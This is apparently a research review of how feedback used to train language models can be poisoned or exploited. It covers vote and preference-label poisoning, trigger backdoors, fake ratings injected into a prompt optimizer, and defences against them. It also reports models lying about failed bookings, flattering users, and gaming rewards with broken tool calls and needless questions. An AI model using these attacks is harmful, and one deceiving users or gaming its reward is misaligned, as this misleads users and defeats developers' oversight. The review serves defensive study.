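| Sun, Zhou and colleagues | Critiques and scores | AI judge | 0.726 against 0.678 | Scores only | Format and extra attempts |
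| Ye and Benton | Full written judgements | Claude Opus | Over-optimization came later | Scores only, from equally many judgements | Format, perhaps helped by the grader's reasoning |
| *Text2Grad* | Marked phrases with reasons | GPT-4o | 66.1% against 62.5% on code | One score per answer | Probably effort as well as format |
| Luo and colleagues | Comments | GPT-5-nano | 38.7% against 38.4% on maths | Scores from the same judge | No clear gain |
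| *OpenClaw-RL* | Verdicts and hints from replies | Simulated users | 10 sessions against 14 | Verdicts only | Format |

Most of the raters in these studies were AI models, which can write a long critique at almost the same cost as a score. None of the studies compares one critique with as many grades or choices as the same money would buy, which is the useful comparison for a developer who pays people.

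None of these experiments tests a dishonest rater. The annotators had no stake in the outcome, the AI judges had instructions to be accurate, and the simulated users truthfully reported their scripted preferences. Some methods might offer protection by accident. Both Nvidia projects discard judgements that other raters don't share, which could stop a single liar but not a group that had agreed on what to write.

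Ye and Benton's result doesn't extend to dishonest raters. Their grader resisted over-optimization because it had learned to judge as the expert did. If the expert had secretly favoured one brand and given plausible reasons, the grader would probably have learned the same bias.

Luo and colleagues write that their method can use vague or low-quality comments, but that the comments must be "non-deceptive". In the wool example, a rater who swapped his comments would call the bleach answer "accurate and clear" 90% of the time and the dry-cleaner answer 10% of the time. When asked for an accurate and clear answer, the model would then recommend the dry cleaner 3% of the time instead of 69%. The calculation would be the same if he had pressed thumbs up instead of writing "accurate and clear".

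## Experiments in which the feedback is manipulated

In the wool calculation, a dishonest rater does as much harm with a thumbs-up as with a written comment, because he can only judge answers that someone else has chosen. Manipulators in experiments usually control more. Some also write the questions, some edit the answers or everyone's scores, and in some experiments the manipulator is the model being trained.

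### Planting a false fact with 200 votes

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* can write prompts and vote on the replies, but he can't write the replies or edit the training data. One of his aims is to make a 7-billion-parameter model produce the false claim that an invented animal exists. His prompts make this claim one of two likely replies, and he votes for it when it appears.

The researchers assembled these conversations themselves instead of running a live service. In a separate check, GPT-5 produced the false reply 43% of the time and the model they mainly trained produced it 68% of the time, often enough for an attacker to vote on it. They then mixed 200 of the attacker's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies.

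Before training, the model chose the false claim over a denial in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had written the prompts. When the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, it did so in 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the manipulation.

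A model guessing at random whether the animal exists would pick the false option half the time. The 51% may therefore mean that the votes removed the model's confidence in the denial without giving it much belief in the claim. The votes had much less effect on open questions such as "What is this animal?", which are a harder test. Even with 2,000 false ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

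Training the model to write insecure code was easier than teaching it about the invented animal. With the original 200 false ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open programming tasks. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that this is because the model could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so training only had to change which version it tended to write. By contrast, the invented animal required the model to learn something new that contradicted what it had learned before.

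### Why one bit was enough

Each vote determined only whether training should make a reply more or less likely. The prompt had already set the reply's topic and made it possible for the model to produce the false claim. Two hundred votes carry at most 200 bits of information, and these carried far fewer because they all supported the same claim. The description of the animal entered the training data as text, in the prompt and in the model's reply.

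The attacker could therefore convey much more through the feedback channel than two buttons alone would allow. A developer who trains on rated conversations accepts the prompt along with the vote, so a user's feedback can include any question he chooses to ask. A paid annotator who rates answers to the developer's own prompts may have the same two buttons, but he can't choose the subject. The experiment is good evidence against judging a channel by its buttons alone, but weaker evidence that two buttons are as easy to abuse as a text box, because the attacker also had a text box.

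Honest votes gave little protection against false ones. In the experiment on false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% after training on 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of false votes, not their share. The researchers attribute this to the false votes all pushing the model in the same direction, while the honest votes are mostly about other subjects and don't counteract them.

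This also limits the defences from voting theory. Taking the median protects an answer that several people rate, but nobody else rates the attacker's conversations. If the developer discarded every rating that a second person hadn't confirmed, she would also lose most of her honest feedback, because users rarely rate one another's conversations.

*LLM Hypnosis* doesn't test a defence, but the choice of training method made a large difference to the attack's success. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the same attack produced the false claim in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. The paper describes this as comparable to KTO and concludes that the weakness isn't specific to one method. The results do show that the attack can work with DPO, but 11% is far below the 65% for KTO, and I wouldn't call the two methods equally vulnerable on this evidence.

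### Altered pairs and the size of the dose

Earlier experiments mostly gave the attacker access to the comparison data. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered 3% of the pairs in a public dataset and trained 22 models on the result with DPO. To create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, they added a trigger phrase to the questions and rewrote the preferred answers to mention a chosen target, such as a car brand or a politician.

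When the trigger was present, models trained on the poisoned data named the target more often than models trained on clean data. The average increase across four targets ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, mentions of the target usually changed by less than 2 points, which would make the backdoor hard to find. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for one with 32 billion.

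Fu and colleagues also varied the dose. For one model, Llama-3-8B, and one brand, their fitted curve is

f = e^(143.4r − 7.41),

where f is how often the model names the brand and r is the share of altered pairs. This gives 0.06% with no altered pairs, 0.25% when 1% of pairs are altered, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. Their curve for this brand suggests nearly the opposite, because the first 1% adds only about a fifth of a percentage point and most of the damage comes later.

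The share of poisoned data also mattered less than some of the attacker's other choices. With the same model, the same brand and 3% of pairs poisoned, changing only the trigger phrase increased the effect from 6 points to 94. *SAFER* (2025) describes earlier attacks that worked with much less poisoned data, including one that planted a harmful backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the data and one that reversed only 0.3% of preference labels, which the attacker had selected. There is probably no percentage of dishonest feedback that is safe in general, because the amount an attacker needs depends on how well he chooses his examples.

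All of these attacks involve more than a rater choosing the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues' first attack rewrites answers, which a supplier of training data could do but someone choosing between two finished answers couldn't. Their second attack, which is closer to ordinary rating, swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of pairs, again with a trigger, to make a model less helpful or less honest. Fu and colleagues favoured pairs of similar overall quality, where a reversed choice would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Helpfulness proved much easier to damage than honesty.

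### Defending against chosen errors

Several training methods tolerate random mistakes in preference labels, but an attacker's changes aren't random. When Fu and colleagues tested one such method, rDPO, against swapped pairs, quality fell by an average of 28.6 points, only slightly less than the 30.0 points with ordinary DPO. With IPO, the best of the five methods they tried, it fell by 22.7 points.

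Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence for labels that an attacker has chosen to reverse. They analyse a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, p the probability that the current model gives to the honest choice, and β a constant that the developer sets. Each label then pushes the weights as follows:

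- An honest label pushes them by β(1 − p)v.
- A reversed label pushes them by βpv in the opposite direction.

If the model already agrees with the honest choice 90% of the time, the false label produces an update nine times as large as the honest one would, and nothing in training identifies the label as false.

The difference between the two pushes is always βv, whatever the model currently predicts. Before training, the developer can therefore calculate how much damage each reversed label could do, even without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues' main method removes the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight.

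They tested both on 160,000 comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. This is a severe test, and they don't claim that the rate is realistic. They measured how much the trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Attack | Training without trimming | High-impact pairs removed | High-impact pairs given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
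| Reverse the labels with the largest effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Reverse labels to reach a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row is close to a best case for the defence, because the attacker changed the kind of pairs that the defence removes. In the second row, all three versions also had a penalty for moving far from the starting weights, and trimming improved on that penalty by only 9% and 5%. The developer also has to set an upper limit on the number of false labels. If she sets it too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if she sets it too high, she loses more good data. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than it prevented.

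This tradeoff is hard to avoid, because v also appears in the honest push. Comparing bleach with a dry cleaner can teach the model more than comparing two polite greetings, and a liar can do more harm with it for the same reason. Removing high-impact pairs makes the channel less manipulable by making it less expressive. The guarantees cover only the simplified model. In a full language model, the features change during training, and Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for small models of that kind.

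Other defences look for the false labels. *SAFER* examines the internal features of a reward model to find the annotations that most influence its safety judgements, and describes other methods that filter data using rules of thumb or several models together. A developer can also replace raters with a program that scores answers by fixed rules. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that no outside preference labels then enter training, so an attacker has none to corrupt. This works for a sum with a known answer but helps little with wool, where someone still has to write the rules.

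### When a language model reads the feedback

Attackers have another option when a language model reads the feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that improve a chatbot's standing instructions instead of its weights. The chatbot answers a batch of requests, a separate model scores the answers, and a language model called the optimizer reads the requests, answers and scores and rewrites the instructions to get higher scores. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 rounds with GPT-4.1 as both chatbot and optimizer.

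Harmful compliance is the share of 300 harmful test requests that the chatbot fulfilled. The table compares the starting rate with the highest rate after any round, because a developer might stop after any of them. Some changes differ by 0.01 from the difference between the other two columns because of rounding.

| What the attacker did | Score in use | Start | Highest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
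| Sent harmful requests | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Sent harmful requests | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Replaced the scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Put false feedback inside requests | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Did so in 10% of the data | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Put false feedback inside requests | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |

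When the system used its normal helpfulness score, harmful requests alone did not help the attacker, and after the first batch the optimizer added instructions to put safety first. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a correctness score, the same requests raised harmful compliance by 0.18, even though nobody had tampered with the feedback. They suspect that the helpfulness score had also been rewarding harmlessness. Switching to a score that measures one quality more purely can remove a protection that the developer didn't know she had.

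Replacing the scores did far more damage, although each score was only a number. The optimizer was still instructed to increase helpfulness, but it followed the scores, which now rose when answers were harmful. A second, quite different optimizer gave almost the same result, +0.45. A bare number is also hard to check because it doesn't show what it measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking several independent scores for large disagreements, but they didn't test this.

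In one experiment, an attacker with no access to the scores added text that looked like a high rating to requests likely to produce harmful answers. The optimizer treated this text as a real rating. When the scores measured correctness, the attack did as much damage as controlling every score.

This weakness is specific to text. A thumbs-up is stored in its own database field, which nothing a user types in a question can change. A language model receives the question, the answer, the rating and its own instructions as one stream of text, and has to infer which is which. It may mistake content for a rating, as here, or for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

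An honest rater could cause the same confusion by accident, for example by quoting the worst line of the wool answer, "Use chlorine bleach on any stain that remains", and then explaining why it is wrong. A careless reader could mistake the quotation for the rater's advice. The more freely raters can write, the more often their messages will contain sentences that don't express their own views.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues marked where each user's text began and ended, so that the optimizer could recognise a false rating as part of the request. This reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness scores, but a rise of 0.07 still doubled the starting rate. The markers only help the optimizer distinguish real ratings from user text, whereas storing ratings in a separate database field enforces the distinction even if the optimizer doesn't recognise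 it.

Some systems that use text feedback are more vulnerable to manipulation than others. A developer could have one model convert each critique into yes-or-no judgements and use only those in training, as Nvidia did in *RLBFF*. A false instruction in a critique might still mislead the converting model, but the worst result would be a wrong yes or no.

### When the model exploits its raters

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trains a chatbot with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who all give honest feedback. The researchers built settings for therapy, booking tickets, giving advice on risky choices and answering political questions.

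In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, the chatbot told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, even though the starting model had safety training. It also emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

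One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix in ratings from standard safety datasets. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when such data made up to 75% of its training. It did improve the chatbot's scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. The benchmarks were poor at detecting harm anyway, since the trained model scored the same as the original when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible.

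The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy setting, the filter could recognise harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from borderline replies that had passed the filter. Rating harm on a five-point scale did not clearly work better than a yes-or-no filter.

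As in the experiment with the invented animal, each rating carried only one bit, but the text around the ratings made targeting possible. The chatbot could read about each user before it replied, so it could learn which kinds of people approved of harmful advice. The researchers point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator judging its answer. It therefore can't single out gullible annotators, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

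The researchers built in the weaknesses that the model exploited, as they did with the gullible therapy users. In the setting for advice on risky choices, for instance, they assumed that people who chose the harmful option would have a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic.

### Adding the audience's reasons

A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), compared two forms of feedback from the same audience. El and Zou trained two models, each with 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people read two versions of each message, wrote down their thoughts and chose a version. One method trained the model only on the version that most people chose, while the other also trained it to predict everyone's written thoughts.

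The models learned to mislead the readers, even though the readers had no wish to mislead anyone. With either method, harmful or deceptive content increased in 9 of 10 combinations of model and measure, although the models were told to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found each problem.

| Model and problem | Before | Choices only | Choices and thoughts |
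|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, false product claims | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, false product claims | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, election disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Across all ten combinations, problems rose by an average of 0.95 percentage points with choices alone and 1.02 with written thoughts. The thoughts also made the messages slightly more successful. Averaged over the three tasks, the trained models' win rate against the originals was 3.5 points above an even split with choices and 4.1 points above with thoughts. If richer feedback made exploitation easier here, the difference was small, and it was reversed in several cases.

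As in Ye and Benton's experiment, extra effort can't explain the difference, because the readers wrote their thoughts under both methods. But El and Zou didn't include any dishonest readers, and both methods trained the model towards the same winning messages. The study therefore provides little evidence about what dishonest readers could do with written feedback.

### Seven results that don't share a scale

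| Study | What the manipulator controlled | Main effect | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Hypnosis* | One user's prompts and votes | False claim chosen in up to 65% of two-option questions, from 5% | Training with DPO |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of pairs, including the answers' text | Target named 1 to 82 points more often after a trigger | No defence tested for this attack |
| Yang and colleagues | 30% of preference labels | Distance of 0.155 from a cleanly trained model | Removing high-impact pairs (0.018) |
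| Zhao and colleagues, scores | Every score | Harmful compliance up by 0.48 | No defence tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, text | The users' requests | Harmful compliance up by 0.23 | Marking where requests begin and end (0.07) |
| *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* | The model's own replies | Harmful replies to susceptible users | Filtering, in some settings |
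| El and Zou | The model's own messages | More harmful or deceptive content in 9 of 10 cases | No defence tested |

The numbers in this table don't justify ranking pairs as the most dangerous form of feedback and text as the least. The 65% comes from a test in which guessing would score 50%, the 82 points count mentions of a name after a secret phrase, and the 0.48 is the highest of many measurements. Also, two of the manipulators were models in training, not people.

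The attackers' access differed even more than the measurements did. In Zhao and colleagues' study, false numbers did twice as much damage as false text under the helpfulness score, but the attacker who falsified the numbers controlled every rating and the one who falsified the text controlled none. Fu and colleagues' attacker could rewrite answers, while the user in *LLM Hypnosis* had to get the model to write them. The learning methods also differed, since some systems updated a model's weights and Zhao and colleagues' optimizer only rewrote the model's instructions.

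None of these studies compares votes and critiques fairly, by giving the same attacker equal weight in training with each. The result of such a comparison would probably depend on who writes the prompts. An attacker who chooses the prompts can get a false claim into the training data without writing a critique. If the developer chooses them, the attacker would need a critique to introduce a claim that no answer contains.

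## Evidence from deployed systems

Users of a public chatbot write their own prompts, as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* did, and a developer who trains on their feedback can't choose who sends it. Deployed systems can therefore show which problems arise with real users, but most cases have no control group. If a chatbot gets worse after an update that changed several things, the decline alone doesn't show which change caused it or whether another form of feedback would have prevented it. Some developers do run A/B tests, which give the old and new versions to different users at the same time.

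### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Tay was meant to learn more as it chatted with more people. Users could send it any text they liked. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Microsoft had tested Tay and built filters before the launch, but had not prepared for this attack.

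Microsoft's statement didn't explain how the attack on its chatbot Tay worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated the phrase and learned it. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states as fact that Tay trained on its conversations and that the attackers skewed this data. Microsoft's statement says only that the company expected the AI to improve through more interaction.

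If Microsoft's chatbot Tay merely repeated what people typed, its offensive tweets required no training and were a failure of output filtering. Offensive replies to people who hadn't used the "repeat after me" command would be better evidence that Tay learned from users, but they could also have come from text that Microsoft used before the launch. The case shows that coordinated users can find a weakness in a public chatbot within hours, but it is weak evidence that text feedback is easier to poison than votes.

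### Votes from the public

Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that the company opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could pick a reason from a menu and write a comment. Meta collected this feedback for months before training on it, which gave its researchers time to check it.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of the conversations. Users had voted on about 4% of the replies. The researchers took samples of the replies and had three crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, judge whether each one was good.

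| What the user did | Number of replies | Share crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't vote | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A thumbs-up adds little information here, because most replies without a vote were good too. Crowdworkers thought that about 49% of the replies with a thumbs-down were good, based on an average of the last four rows weighted by size. The menu divides these replies into groups in which between 38% and 71% were considered good, so even four fixed reasons add useful information. Some of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers may not be error, since crowdworkers have to guess what the user meant to ask.

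Public votes were much less useful than paid judgements for training a reward model. A model trained on about 94,000 votes was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements was 88.8% accurate. Combining the two datasets, after removing suspicious users, raised accuracy to 89.2%, but accuracy at distinguishing safe from unsafe messages fell from 90.4% to 87.6%. The test favours the paid judgements because crowdworkers also supplied its correct answers.

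Meta then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on replies that a reward model had labelled good or bad. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Users of the public site also gave it more thumbs-up (3.47% of replies, up from 2.12%) and slightly fewer thumbs-down. But the improvement doesn't show how much the public's votes helped, because the reward model had learned from paid judgements and safety data as well as votes, and the researchers had added rules to catch faults it missed, such as repeated phrases. In tests on a smaller version, training directly on the votes brought no significant gain.

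### How many users acted in bad faith

Xu, Ju and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. They counted 26% of conversations as adversarial and estimated that around 30% of users behaved this way.

These figures count people who insulted or provoked the chatbot, whether or not they voted dishonestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged as good 81% of the replies that had received a thumbs-up, 77% of those without a vote and 36% of those marked off topic. The researchers conclude that much of this feedback may have been genuine. The share of dishonest votes is unknown but was probably well below 26%.

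The share of hostile users also depends on how people find the system. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial, promoted with advertisements, that had far fewer adversarial conversations. After the launch, press and social media coverage brought in many people who wanted to argue about politics or about Meta.

### Comments and corrections

Meta didn't use the public's written comments to train BlenderBot 3x. Meta's best comparison of comments with other feedback is in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), in which paid crowdworkers talked to two smaller chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, that searched the internet before replying. The crowdworkers said whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they explained why and then corrected the step that had gone wrong, by writing a better search query, marking a useful search result or rewriting the reply.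 The table shows the share of good replies after training on each kind of feedback.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Votes, with the best method tested | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step, and votes | 47.0% | 59.1% |

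Written comments did no better than votes, even though they can express far more. The training method was crude because it only trained the model to produce the comment, and later methods such as Song and colleagues' make better use of critiques. Corrections did better because they specified what the model should write and which step to change. Every chatbot message had a vote, but only about 17% had a rewritten reply.

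Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, trained one model to recognise bad replies and another to rewrite them using the user's comment, then trained BlenderBot 2 on the results. This raised its share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%. Only about 62% of the corrections passed their filter, which favoured comments with enough detail to guide a new reply. A comment such as "You are talking nonsense!" shows that a reply was bad but not how to improve it.

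When the model could read the user's next message, its accuracy at recognising bad replies rose from 75% to 96% on the crowdworkers' data, but only from 57% to 60% on the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Guessing would score 50%. The crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong with every bad reply, while the public could change the subject or leave. The model also wasn't trained on the public's conversations, so 60% isn't an upper limit. Still, an experiment with paid raters can greatly overstate how much information an open text box will collect from ordinary users.

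### Catching trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to find dishonest raters. The researchers trained a model on 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages. The messages were real, but the users were simulated, half of them honest and half trolls. In a comparison where all the users were honest, the model made errors 4% of the time.

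Their most successful defence trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. It removes every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes any remaining labels that disagree. The table shows the error rate for three kinds of troll.

| What the trolls did | No defence | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious users and labels removed | Trolls' data removed using the true answers |
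|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only subtly unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Discarding whole users without checking individual labels was less effective, with an error rate of 23% for the first kind of troll. The combined method also removed a lot of good data. Against the same trolls, only 54% of the examples it removed should have been removed.

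Both defences did more harm than good against the trolls in the last row. These trolls wrote unsafe messages without obvious warning signs, and the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* has the same advantage. The method can also mistake experts for trolls, because an expert may keep disagreeing with the predictions.

On real BlenderBot 3 conversations, a method that considered each user's other messages was again better at finding bad messages than one that judged each message separately. But the test looked for bad messages, and the researchers had no real votes known to be dishonest.

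### Rewarding the user's reaction

Users who never vote on a chatbot's replies still react to them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained models to predict these reactions, using 3.1 million BlenderBot replies and the messages that followed. For each new message, a chatbot wrote 20 replies and a model picked the one most likely to get the chosen reaction. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

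| Reaction sought | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more provocative, perhaps because people answer when someone annoys them. Selecting for long replies produced the version that crowdworkers liked most, but it was less friendly than the original. A developer who looked only at the crowdworkers' choices would have missed the drop in friendliness.

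All three signals recorded one bit per reply, so their different effects come from what the developer decided to count, not from the size of the message space. The chatbot's increased hostility didn't require any user to be dishonest.

### How approval made GPT-4o flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery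 in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user is proud of her plan to bleach a wool jumper. An honest reply scores 6 on the main reward and 4 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 5 and 8. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 5.8 to 5.3. If the developer raises that share to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 5.9 to 5.4, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

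OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up, so good ratings were poor evidence that it had improved. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

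The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for flattery before releases and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Neither account mentions an attack. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user valued the facts or the praise. A text box might not have revealed this either, because someone who enjoyed the flattery might have written that the answer was insightful. The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without those ratings, but it published no such comparison.

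### Purchases and complaints

A more recent system, LOFA, learns from both what shoppers do and what they write. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*) built it from the logs of Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com, and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, a model ranks products in conversations that ended in a purchase, and its reward depends on how high it ranked the product the shopper bought. First place earns 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The model gets −1 if it breaks the required format.

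The second stage uses the shopper's next message. A language model sorts these messages into explicit criticism, requirements the assistant could have inferred, rejection without a reason, comparisons between products, and changes of subject. It discards the changes of subject and writes a short explanation of each remaining complaint. As with the hints in *OpenClaw-RL*, the assistant then learns to reply as it would have if it had already seen the complaint and explanation.

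| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Written feedback only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then written feedback | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mostly taught the model what to recommend, and messages mostly taught it how to respond to complaints. Although purchases are a narrow signal, they produced the larger improvement. Written feedback alone barely changed the ranking. Rejections without a reason were also useful. When the researchers left them out, the share of complaints resolved fell from 60.2% to 58.0%.

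These results come from stored conversations, not from shoppers using the trained model. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether each new reply would have resolved the shopper's complaint. One published example suggests that it accepted claims too readily. A shopper wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original assistant offered sets listed as arriving the next day. The trained model's reply recommended sets from some of the same brands and said that they supported 30-minute delivery, and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed it. Zhang, Mao and colleagues present this as a success, but they don't show delivery data that would confirm the claim, so the model may have learned to promise what the shopper wanted.

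The filter removes irrelevant messages, but the paper describes no check for dishonest ones. A seller could complain that the assistant should have suggested his brand, and the filter might keep the complaint as a useful preference. Faking purchases would at least cost him money, as in Kartik's model of costly lies. The system can also misread honest people. In the delivery example, it treated the shopper's silence as a complete rejection, although people leave conversations for many reasons.

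### New versions every five hours

Some companies now train their models on feedback from people using them for work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described in March 2026 how it trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. These include whether a user keeps the agent's edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. The company turns these reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

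In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Because the test had a control group, it is stronger evidence that users' behaviour changed than a comparison over time would be. But Cursor also rewards both signals in training, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings, so they aren't enough on their own to establish that the code got better.

The model also learned to game these signals. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, it produced broken tool calls (failed attempts to use a program) to avoid negative rewards. It also put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions, which avoided the risk of having an edit rejected. Releasing versions so often lets Cursor train on the current model's behaviour instead of an older one's, which Cursor says reduces the risk of over-optimization. But it also leaves Cursor far less time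 to check the feedback than Meta had.

Cognition, another maker of coding tools, describes a slower approach. It studied how long its own staff took to switch away from an early bug-finding agent and adjusted the training reward to match. It also read staff comments on each version and found a fault in how the agent reported bugs. Staff are easier to trust than the public, and a developer can act on a comment without training the model on it directly.

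### Which failures happened, and which nobody could see

Three kinds of failure appear in these cases, often together.

| System | Lost information | Bad-faith users | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Not the main problem | A coordinated attack | No evidence |
| BlenderBot 3 | Few votes, and vague comments | Many hostile users, but an unknown number of dishonest votes | More provocation when a model sought replies |
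| GPT-4o | Votes didn't show why users approved | None reported | Probably, towards approval |
| LOFA | Purchases and silence don't give reasons | No described check | Possibly, in the delivery example |
| Composer | Keeping an edit doesn't show that it is correct | None reported | Broken tool calls and needless questions |

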